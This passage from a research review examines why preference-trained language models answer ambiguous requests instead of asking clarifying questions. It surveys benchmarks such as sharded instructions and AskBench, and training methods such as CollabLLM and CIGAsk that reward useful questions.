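RLHF policy: maximise the average of U(goal, one response) over labellers

The labellers whose judgements are used in preference training may guess the user's goal wrongly or have different tastes from the user. Herlihy and colleagues cite evidence that labellers prefer longer and more detailed responses than users do, perhaps because a long response that covers every possibility mainly burdens the person who has to use it. A labeller who sees only one response also can't see what asking the user a question would have achieved later in the conversation.

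In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) similarly suspect that labellers prefer complete answers that presume too much over clarifying questions, which are incomplete responses on their own.

Suppose an assistant that guesses what the user wants is right 60% of the time, so guessing is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first always leads to success but takes time worth 0.1 to the user, so it is worth 0.9 and is the better choice. Now suppose each labeller has one reading in mind and prefers the guess whenever it matches. The guess wins 60% of comparisons, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the model previously asked in one case out of twenty, the best policy would ask in fewer than one in a thousand.

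More generally, if the guess is right with probability p, asking is better when p is below 0.9 but wins the vote only when p is below 0.5. When p is between 0.5 and 0.9, training on these choices teaches the model to guess when it should ask.

Showing labellers the rest of the conversation would not fix the problem in this example. Labellers whose reading matched the guess would compare an immediate success, worth 1, with a success after a question, worth 0.9. They would still choose the guess, so it would still win 60% of the votes. The problem here is that votes count equally, regardless of how much each person gains or loses. Judging one response at a time makes the problem worse if some labellers whose reading did not match also prefer the guess because it looks like a finished answer. If half of them do, the guess wins 80% of comparisons and its lead grows to ln(4), or about 1.39.

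A solution therefore has to consider later turns and average over users. Zhang and colleagues propose simulating the user's reply and the model's next response, then ranking the options by the share of users who get the answer they expected. In the example, asking would score 100% and guessing 60%.

A fair objection to the example is that the user can correct a wrong guess. If a corrected guess is still worth 0.7, guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 on average, almost as much as asking. If it is worth 0.8, guessing is worth 0.92 and the labellers' choice is right. The case for asking is much stronger with agents, because a shop owner whose coding agent has charged customers twice loses far more than a reader who spends a few seconds on a list of the wrong science fiction books.

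Labellers can also consider how a conversation might continue, even though they don't see the rest of it. InstructGPT's evaluators could already count some requests for clarification as helpful, so an experienced labeller could reward a good question. This would be harder to do consistently when a request's ambiguity only becomes clear after someone has answered it.

### Experiments with GPT-4

Herlihy and colleagues tested whether a model trained with RLHF guesses too often. They gave GPT-4 real requests from OpenAssistant and artificial requests for films, gifts and house plants. Each artificial request came from a simulated user with up to four requirements, such as a film's genre and length, and revealed all, some or almost none of them. A second model sorted the responses into types, including direct answers, hedges that covered several possibilities, and sets of up to three questions.

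GPT-4 hedged and asked questions somewhat more often as requests became less complete, but direct answers remained by far the most common response.

The researchers then tested how much asking questions would have helped in the film task. They instructed GPT-4 to ask up to three questions, to hedge, or to respond normally. When it asked questions, another language model played the user and revealed a requirement only if a question mentioned it. The score was the share of the four requirements that the recommended films met. Conversations that began with questions scored nothing at first but scored much higher after the user replied, especially when the original request had revealed almost nothing. Hedging scored worse than answering directly, partly because the measure averaged over every film on the list. The template in the earlier example did well because its value was 0.8 for every user,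 an advantage that a hedge lacks when most of it is irrelevant to each user.

Questions were also the shortest responses to read. When requests left out the most information, GPT-4's direct answers were the longest responses, padded with explanations and extra recommendations.

Changing the instructions was enough to improve GPT-4's results. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information made little difference, but telling it to ask about important missing factors, and otherwise to answer directly, improved its recommendations for incomplete requests and had little effect on complete ones. With the least complete requests, though, it tended to ask more than three questions. The researchers also built a system that looked up the five most similar past requests and used whichever type of response had worked best for them, and this did slightly better still.

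So GPT-4 could ask useful questions but usually didn't unless told to, which fits the earlier suggestion that asking is partly a matter of style. Herlihy and colleagues' own checks give limited support for their conclusion that GPT-4 was good at detecting incomplete requests. On artificial requests, where they knew how much was missing, GPT-4 identified only 14% of the critically incomplete ones and labelled 62% of all requests correctly. The earlier figure of 23% for OpenAssistant came from the same classifier, so it is approximate at best. The check may somewhat understate GPT-4's ability, because it counted missing requirements, while GPT-4 was told to judge whether a good answer was possible without them.

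The simulated users were also unusually cooperative. They never gave up on the conversation and truthfully answered any question that matched one of their requirements. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the simulation could also understate the value of questions, since a real user can give details that a template can't.

The experiments don't show that preference learning caused the guessing, and Herlihy and colleagues present the link to RLHF as a conjecture. GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned on responses in which labellers may have written few questions. A direct test would train copies of the same model on comparisons that differ only in how much of the conversation the labels are based on.

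### Method and common practice

The three assumptions are not equally hard to give up. Judging one response at a time is common practice, but the mathematics does not require it. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of behaviour that contained many actions. The same loss would work for whole conversations, though a person or program would then have to play the user.

Leaving context out of the data is also common practice. But any method that relies on comparisons alone will miss how strongly people prefer a response, because comparisons record only which one they prefer. Ratings could in principle solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's actual values by least squares, the standard way to fit an average, learns each response's average value even when some context is hidden. But people would have to rate responses consistently and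 on a common scale, which is the difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid.

The most fundamental assumption is that a single score can represent the user's preferences. RLHF maximises such a score and DPO assumes one exists, so allowing ties and abstentions changes the training data but still leaves the model with a complete ranking of responses. Several reward models can represent a hard choice, but only if the system does something other than average their scores, such as letting the user decide.

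The improved objective still requires the user to have a goal. In Herlihy and colleagues' formula, the goal is fixed before the conversation starts, and their simulated film-watcher has every requirement from the first message. The formal games that Benavoli and colleagues start from also assume that the human knows what they value and the machine must learn it. An assistant trained this way would have good reason to ask the essay writer what the lesson was, and the writer might well make one up.

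## What trained models do with requests that leave things out

Researchers who test models on incomplete requests usually take a complete request and remove part of it, because they need a right answer to score against. The user in these experiments, normally a simulated one, knows the goal exactly, so the results apply best to cases where users know what they want but haven't fully stated it.

### Instructions revealed in pieces

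Laban and colleagues took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and cut each one into pieces they call shards. In one, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the target and the two rates in later messages, at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose the shard that best fitted the conversation.

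A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a wrong early guess therefore carried no penalty in itself, since the model could try again on the next turn.

The researchers ran fifteen models ten times on each instruction in three settings, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, scored as follows:

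| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

With all the shards in one message, the fifteen models kept 95% of their original scores on average, so cutting up the instructions lost little information. With one shard per turn, they scored 39% lower than on the originals. (Laban and colleagues also give the drop as 35% and as 25 percentage points, but their detailed results match the 39%.) Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller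 experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two shards was enough to cause a drop.

The spread of scores across the ten runs helps distinguish a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. On average, aptitude (the score at the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles) rose by 112%.

These measures need careful interpretation when every score is 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the instruction in only seven runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The result means that models could still solve most instructions some of the time, but a user who has only one conversation may get a failed run.

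Less random sampling didn't help much in sharded conversations. At the lowest temperature setting, which makes a model nearly always choose its most likely next token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete instructions but was still about 30 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user at the same setting. A small difference in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

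### The cost of answering early

Models often answered before they had enough information, and these early attempts seem to have made their later answers worse. In the maths and Python tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Both scores are below the roughly 80 that the models averaged on the same two tasks when they had the original instruction. In the other four tasks, models mostly attempted an answer from the first message, so early and late attempts could not be compared.

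This comparison can't show that answering early caused the failures. For instance, models may have answered early more often on the Python problems, which were harder for them than the maths problems.

A second experiment is more convincing. At the end of a sharded conversation, the user restated all the requirements in a single message and the model had one more try. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 this way, compared with 90.9 when the same list came at the start. It had all the information both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score. Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their own previous attempts, produced longer and longer answers, and neglected what the user had said in the middle turns. They advise users to collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation with it.

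Sharding doesn't always hurt performance. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Each new sentence left the earlier translation largely intact, whereas learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

The simulated user never gave up and always revealed everything in the end, so the researchers think their figures understate the problem. But it also revealed one fact per message regardless of what the assistant said, which few real people do. That could make the figures overstate the problem. The experiment left out creative writing, so it doesn't show whether essays would suffer in the same way.

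The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025. *Found in Conversation* (2026) uses the same sharded tasks to study how training could fix the problem in five models, including 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. These results can't establish how a frontier model released in 2026 would perform.

### Requirements that nobody states

In the sharded test, the user eventually supplies every missing detail. Developers who build a product on a language model often never supply them, because they write one prompt and use it for thousands of conversations. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that such a prompt leaves out.

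The study covered three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and errors in model outputs. At least one of three people considered each requirement important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was present in some prompts and missing from others. Programs and AI judges checked the outputs, and the AI judges agreed with people about 96% of the time.

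Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a short summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that some format requirements are so widely shared that developers have already trained models to meet them. A weather warning matters only on some trips, so the model has to infer when to give one.

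Correct guesses were also unstable when the prompt or the model changed. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated. After a model update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no reason to test for it.

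Adding the missing requirements to a prompt is only a partial remedy, because models met requirements less often when a prompt contained many of them. They met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met many others less often without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3%.

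Yang and colleagues then had an algorithm search for the best subset of requirements to state. Its prompts performed 3.8% better on average than the prompts with 19 requirements, and were more than 40% shorter. The best prompt for a given model leaves out much of what that model does anyway. But the developer then depends on the behaviors most likely to change with the next update, so somebody has to keep checking the omitted requirements. The main experiments used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and a newer model may handle longer lists.

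### Whether models ask

A model could also ask for missing details instead of guessing. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a test built from four existing sets of questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For 400 questions, a language model removed or blurred important details and listed what it had taken out. In one medical example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became "a patient" with chest pain. The model under test had up to three turns and had to give an answer in the last one. An AI judge played the user and revealed only what the model asked for.

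| Model | Correct answers | Every missing detail obtained before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 33.2% | 21.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 93% on complete questions from the same four sources, so the missing details mattered. It seldom obtained all of the missing details, though a model that asked for three of four would count as a failure on this measure. It never asked for more once it had everything it needed.

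Zhao and colleagues added a set of vague and clear tasks from an earlier benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked at least one question on 12% of the vague tasks, GPT-4.1 on 18% and Qwen2.5 on 65%, and none of them asked about the clear ones. The rates for vague tasks are probably imprecise. All the reported ones are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that there were only 17 vague tasks and that Gemini asked about two of them.

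If models ask too rarely, a developer could simply tell them to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried this with the same Qwen2.5 model on 1,952 questions about financial tables. In that collection, about 16% of questions are ambiguous, for instance because the table covers two years and the question doesn't name one. The answer score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one:

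| Method | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Choose at each turn | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |

When the model could choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked more often when the question was clear than when it wasn't. Li and colleagues also report that prompted models asked vague questions that failed to bring out the missing information. After fine-tuning, the models gave better answers but stopped asking questions altogether, even though the example conversations included clarifications. One possible explanation, based on the earlier arithmetic on demonstrations, is that if most examples contain direct answers, a program that always takes the likelier option will never ask.

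A prompt that makes the model ask first did much better on AskBench, where the model answered 49% of questions correctly and obtained every missing detail half the time. The difference between the two tests makes sense, because every question in that part of AskBench lacks something, while most of the financial questions are complete. A test of only incomplete requests can't measure the downside of asking too much.

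The Qwen results come from one small model, and an instruction can work better than it did there. Herlihy and colleagues improved GPT-4's film recommendations by telling it to ask about important missing factors and otherwise answer directly. A model probably has to be fairly capable to apply such an instruction selectively.

### When the answers don't help

Asking is useful only if the model can use the reply. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested this with planning puzzles in which a person has told a robot only some of their goals. The person also has mistaken beliefs about the starting situation and expects the robot to follow a plan based on those beliefs. A language model is given the robot's situation, the person's version of it and the person's plan, and must list all the person's goals. The plan contains clues to the goals the person left out. For example,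 if it includes calibrating a rover's camera for a certain target, the person may want a picture of that target.

None of the models asked a question unprompted. That is weak evidence about ordinary conversation, since the prompt directly told them to name the goals. The researchers then had each model write questions, had another language model answer them as the person, and repeated the original prompt with the answers included. The table shows how often two of the models listed exactly the right goals in each type of puzzle:

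| Puzzle | Gemma 4 (26B), before | After questions | Qwen3.5 (27B), before | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making sandwiches | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Directing rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Directing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped a great deal with stacking blocks, but it made Qwen3.5 worse on the other four tasks. After the exchange, both models were much more likely to add goals that the person didn't have. The share of Qwen3.5's lists with such goals rose from 11% to 36%.

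The simulated person was partly to blame, because it sometimes gave false information. At other times it listed all the goals, leaving the model nothing to work out. Sikes and Sreedharan tested only open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, and many runs of the largest one did not finish. Their results still show why counting the questions an assistant asks is a poor way to evaluate it.

### Does training cause the rush to answer?

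There is a good theoretical reason to blame preference training, since labels on single responses can favour a guess over a question. The best direct test of this explanation, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), is now fairly old. It studied three ways people establish that they understand each other: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question and acknowledging what they said. The researchers took real conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another, and had GPT-3.5 write the first person's next message at each point. Averaged over the three behaviours and three kinds of conversation, GPT-3.5 was 77.5% less likely than people to do these things. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked a follow-up question in 28% of messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3%,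 and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, and saved ten versions during instruction tuning and ten more during DPO. Further instruction tuning had no clear effect on the model's agreement with people about when to use each behaviour, but further DPO steadily reduced it. Llama models that others had trained on human preferences showed the same pattern. After DPO, the three behaviours became 12% less frequent and agreement with people fell by 43%. Reinforcement learning with PPO had a similar but smaller effect.

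The preference data for Mistral contained a likely reason. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses but in 18.4% of the rejected ones.

This is decent evidence that preference training on such data makes a model worse at judging when to ask. It doesn't show that preference training removed the clarifying questions. Mistral asked for clarification in only 0.5% of messages after instruction tuning and 0.9% after DPO, a rise within the margin of error. Its follow-up questions did fall, from 20% of messages to 16%.

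The experiment also does not rule out instruction tuning as a cause. The first saved version had already had some instruction tuning, so the lack of a trend shows only that more of it changed little. In the instruction-tuning data used for Mistral, the assistant asked a question in only about 12% of conversations. The data were also synthetic and may have passed on the habits of the models that generated them.

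Pretraining could also contribute. Most writers cannot question their readers, so a model trained on written text may see many more answers than requests for clarification. None of these studies measures that effect.

Some of the damage in long conversations may have a separate cause. When Laban and colleagues restated every requirement at the end, GPT-4o no longer needed to ask anything, but still did worse than in a new conversation. A habit of answering early can explain why the conversation contained wrong attempts, but not why the model relied on them after receiving the full instruction. *Found in Conversation* reports that training can largely close the gap, using a model's own answers to complete instructions as the only examples of good answers. This suggests the models already had the ability they needed, but doesn't show which stage of training failed to bring it out.

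Assistants trained to follow instructions do not always ask fewer questions than people do. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions in 29% of messages, about as often as the human supporters, but it hardly ever asked for clarification. The data and labels that developers choose probably matter more than the general training method. Preference training seems to have made the problem worse in several older, small models, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro because the intermediate versions of these models are not public.

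### When a guess is what the user wants

Many of these results also show that models can guess well, so answering early is not always a fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the AskBench questions correctly but obtained every missing detail in only 12% of cases, so in at least 44% of cases it was right without some of the details. Yang and colleagues found that models met 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts even when nobody stated them. In such cases, a question would only delay the user.

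Some of these successes may depend on help that an essay writer's request doesn't provide. Many AskBench questions are multiple choice, so the options can hint at what is missing, and a model may have seen the original question in its training data.

Tests can also exaggerate the need to ask. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes another set of sharded conversations, with labels for the point at which the model has enough information to answer. Eight people checked the set and repeatedly found that some of the details it treated as necessary only confirmed what anyone would assume. A model that answered before receiving such a detail would have been right, but the labels would have counted its answer as premature. The researchers removed these details from the requirements and dropped other faulty items, leaving 423 of the original 504 conversations.

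Wrong guesses weaken the case for guessing. In the earlier example, where guessing succeeded 60% of the time and asking was worth 0.9, guessing was better only if a corrected guess was worth more than 0.75. GPT-4o's scores can be used to estimate the real value. It scored 59.1 when the shards came one at a time and 90.9 when they came together, so it kept about 65% of its success. This estimate is crude because those conversations involved several new details instead of one correction, and a model that asks also has to combine information from more than one turn. But it suggests that when a user has to correct an assistant within the same conversation, the user loses a few seconds typing and the assistant is also less likely to succeed.

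## Training models to ask for what the user has not said

An assistant's wrong guess can spoil the rest of a conversation, but asking about everything wastes the user's time. Training a model to ask well therefore requires some measure of how useful a question is. Unstated goals are the easiest case to start with, because the user already knows them and can state them as soon as the assistant asks.

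### What a question is worth

A question helps only if its answer could change what the assistant does next. Decision theory measures its value like this:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

The first term is an average over the answers the user might give, weighted by their probabilities. If every answer would lead to the same action, the first two terms are equal and asking only takes up the user's time.

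*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula without the cost term and limits the number of questions instead. In its example, a user requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table matters more.

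As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 60% chance that the user wants an oak table and a 40% chance that they want a walnut one, and that they are equally likely to want pancakes or cereal. Any competent picture is worth 0.4, the right table adds 0.5 and the right food adds 0.1. The best guess, oak and pancakes, is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 on average. Each question the user is asked subtracts 0.1.

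| Question | Expected value after the answer | Gain over guessing | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wood is the table? | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| What are they eating? | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The assistant should ask about the table and then draw the picture. If it followed a rule of asking about whatever is least certain, it would have asked about the food, which is a 50/50 guess, instead of the table.

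A question can also be worth asking because its answer helps the assistant choose the next question. For example, learning that an essay is for an application may not improve the draft much, but it gives the assistant a reason to ask which course the user is applying to.

A language model doesn't have reliable figures for any of these probabilities and values. Four recent training methods work without them by letting the model ask a question, simulating the user's reply and measuring how good the outcome is.

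### Preference labels that wait for the reply

Zhang and colleagues kept ordinary preference learning but moved the judgement to a later point in the conversation. They used short factual questions that people had typed into Google, for which several annotators had recorded answers. When the annotators' answers differed, each answer stood for a user who meant something different. The procedure for each question was:

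1. One model wrote six clarifying questions, and another wrote a direct answer.
2. For every clarifying question, a simulated user replied on behalf of each person.
3. A further model read each reply and gave a final answer.
4. Each clarifying question scored the share of people who ended up with the answer they expected. The direct answer received a score in the same way.
5. The higher-scoring response in each pair became the winner, and DPO trained the model on the pairs. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tied, the direct answer won.

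Suppose four people ask who won the football championship, and two mean American football while two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football scores 50%, and asking which sport they mean can score 100%. If the model asks about something else, it still has to guess the sport, so it probably scores 50% too, and the direct answer is preferred when the scores are equal.

That tie rule is the method's only penalty for asking. A question wins if it scores even slightly higher, so the labels give almost no weight to the user's time.

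With Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) as the base model, the results on 1,960 questions were as follows. The score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the ones people expected:

| Training | Average number of model turns | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always ask, instruction tuning only | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, then DPO with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
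| Always ask, then DPO with simulated replies | 2 | 36.5 |
| Choose whether to ask, instruction tuning only | 1.40 | 28.2 |
| Choose whether to ask, then DPO with simulated replies | 1.57 | 29.1 |

The two "always ask" versions with DPO learned from the same candidate questions and differed only in how the researchers ranked them. Ranking with an ordinary reward model, trained on judgements of single responses, didn't help here, while ranking by simulating the next exchange added five points. With Llama 2 and Gemma, the ordinary reward model helped a little, but simulation again helped more. This is good evidence that single-response judgements are poor at identifying useful questions, though it doesn't test whether such judgements discourage asking.

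Deciding when to ask was harder. When the Llama 2 version could choose whether to ask, its choices matched people's judgments about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering directly when its own answer would have been correct.

Always asking a clarifying question also improved Llama 3's score on questions with a single correct answer, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. But the improvement may be inflated, because the simulated user knew the expected answer and could have hinted at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating the answer.

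### Rewards over a whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead and included open-ended tasks. To score a possible reply, they had a language model with a hidden goal play the user for the next few turns, and repeated this to produce several possible continuations. Each resulting conversation received a reward:

reward = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

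Task success compares the final product with a known target, such as an existing article or the correct solution to a maths problem. The middle term penalises length, with λ setting the size of the penalty. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over the simulated conversations, and the model learns from it through DPO or PPO.

This penalizes the assistant for taking up the user's time, but it also rewards the assistant for being interactive, whether or not that helps. If a question raises the interactivity rating by 0.3, adds 0.1 to the length penalty and leaves the result unchanged, the reward still goes up by 0.2. A user who only wanted the finished article would have been better off without the question.

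Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) this way and compared it with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to ask questions:

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained with online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the final document to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
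| Interactivity when writing documents | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported average gain in task performance over the best baseline is 18.5% in relative terms, and the absolute gains over prompting are between about two and four points. The largest improvement was in interactivity, which the training had rewarded directly. The trained model also used fewer tokens in maths conversations than either baseline. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

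Looking ahead seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues rewarded only the immediate response in the document task, using the same measures of success, length and interactivity, the results were worse on all three.

Their study with people addresses some doubts about simulated users. 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote documents with either the trained model or an ordinary one. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%.

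### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li and colleagues found that a prompted Qwen2.5 asked the wrong financial questions and that fine-tuning made it stop asking. They developed CIGAsk, a method that gives the model one reward for how it asks and another for when it asks.

The reward for how to ask measures what the user's reply contributed. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with it blanked out:

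information gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without it)

In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future tax), but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, but the simulated user only restated the question, and the model gave the wrong amount. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. If the user's reply raised the frozen copy's probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain would be log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk multiplies the gain by a weight of 0.3, so the reward for asking would be 0.33. If the user only repeated the original question, the reward would be close to zero.

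The copy that scores the model's questions has to be frozen because its scores would otherwise shift as the model learned. When Li and colleagues used the model in training to score its own questions instead, its final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The reward for when to ask relies on labels in the dataset that mark each question as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. It also loses 0.3 if it asks about a clear question, and answering a clear question directly earns no bonus. Separately from both rewards, the model earns credit for a correct final answer. Removing each part shows what it contributes:

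| Version | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Only the reward for how | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Only the reward for when | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

Without the reward for when to ask, the model rarely asked, and its questions failed about twice as often. In some of these failures, it wrote both the question and the user's answer.

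The quality of the simulated user also affected what the model learned. GPT-4o normally simulated the user, and replacing it with a 7-billion-parameter model made little difference. With a 3-billion-parameter simulated user, the trained assistant asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous questions. When the researchers checked eight of this simulated user's replies, only one matched what the user was supposed to want, so training would have done little to reward good questions.

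### The price of needless questions

The full version of CIGAsk still asked for clarification on roughly 26% of the clear questions. Since 84% of the questions in the collection are clear, the user had already said enough in about three-fifths of the conversations where it asked.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a needless question costs. In the earlier example, asking about an incomplete request was worth 0.3 more than guessing, even after subtracting 0.1 for the user's time. Asking about a clear request just loses the 0.1. If 16% of requests are incomplete, as in the financial collection, the average gain over never asking is

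0.16 × (share of incomplete requests asked about) × 0.3 − 0.84 × (share of clear requests asked about) × 0.1

Li and colleagues also trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, which was much more selective. Combining the measured rates with the invented values gives:

| Assistant | Incomplete requests asked about | Clear requests asked about | Average gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 100% | −0.036 |
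| CIGAsk on Qwen2.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.020 |
| CIGAsk on Gemma 2 | 81.3% | 3.1% | 0.036 |
| Asks only when needed | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

The Gemma version misses more of the incomplete requests but helps users more overall, because it seldom questions users whose requests are complete. Always asking makes users worse off, which is consistent with the low score of the prompt that made Qwen2.5 ask first every time.

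With these values, always asking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of requests are incomplete. The share of chat requests that seem to lack something essential is slightly lower, at about a fifth, so a chat assistant has to be selective about when it asks. In the coding sessions, 56% of first instructions omitted an important requirement, so an opening question would usually be worthwhile if the developer could answer it.

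CIGAsk's selectivity depends on training questions that someone has labelled as ambiguous or clear, and most collections of real requests have no such labels. On two sets of general-knowledge questions that it had not seen in training, the model asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of questions, and its direct answers were as good as before. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between versions may be chance.

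### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Pranav M R and colleagues found a way to train without ambiguity labels. They started with complete requests and removed information themselves, so they always knew what was missing. Their material was a collection of very detailed descriptions of photographs:

1. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one.
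2. The researchers hid between 1 and 15 details, and a language model rewrote the rest as a short request.
3. The assistant asked one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user with the full description answered only what the assistant asked.
4. The assistant wrote its own description of the picture, and an AI judge checked it for the hidden details. The reward was the share that the assistant had recovered.

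For a photograph of a road sign, the request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole. The eight hidden details included the black horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it. An assistant that recovered five of the eight would score 0.625.

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request and learned from how each attempt's score compared with the average. A detail that was easy to guess, perhaps a blue sky, would appear in most attempts and raise the average. The assistant therefore gained little from guessing such details and had to improve its questions.

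The results in simulation fit this explanation. The base model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% afterwards. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training.

The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When the choice was left to it, it generally asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered fewer of those details. A version trained with simulated users who could lose patience at any point did no better with impatient users than the ordinary version.

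Training also made the questions broader. The untrained model tended to ask yes-or-no questions about single objects, while the trained one asked what the background or the scene should include. In an audit of the simulated user, 31% of replies to the trained assistant revealed two or more hidden details. The user volunteered almost none of these details off-topic, so it was not revealing everything regardless of the question. But CIGAsk's simulated user was instructed to push back on vague questions and might have rejected some of these broader questions. The kind of question a model learns to ask probably depends on who answers it in training.

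### The trained assistant with real people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, with their plan recorded in advance. Each of 76 people completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, making 456 rounds in total. In each round, the person looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered the assistant's questions until they chose to stop or had answered fifteen. An image generator then produced an image.

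The table gives averages per round. The similarity gains show how much closer the final description and image came to the originals than the person's first prompt would have, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match:

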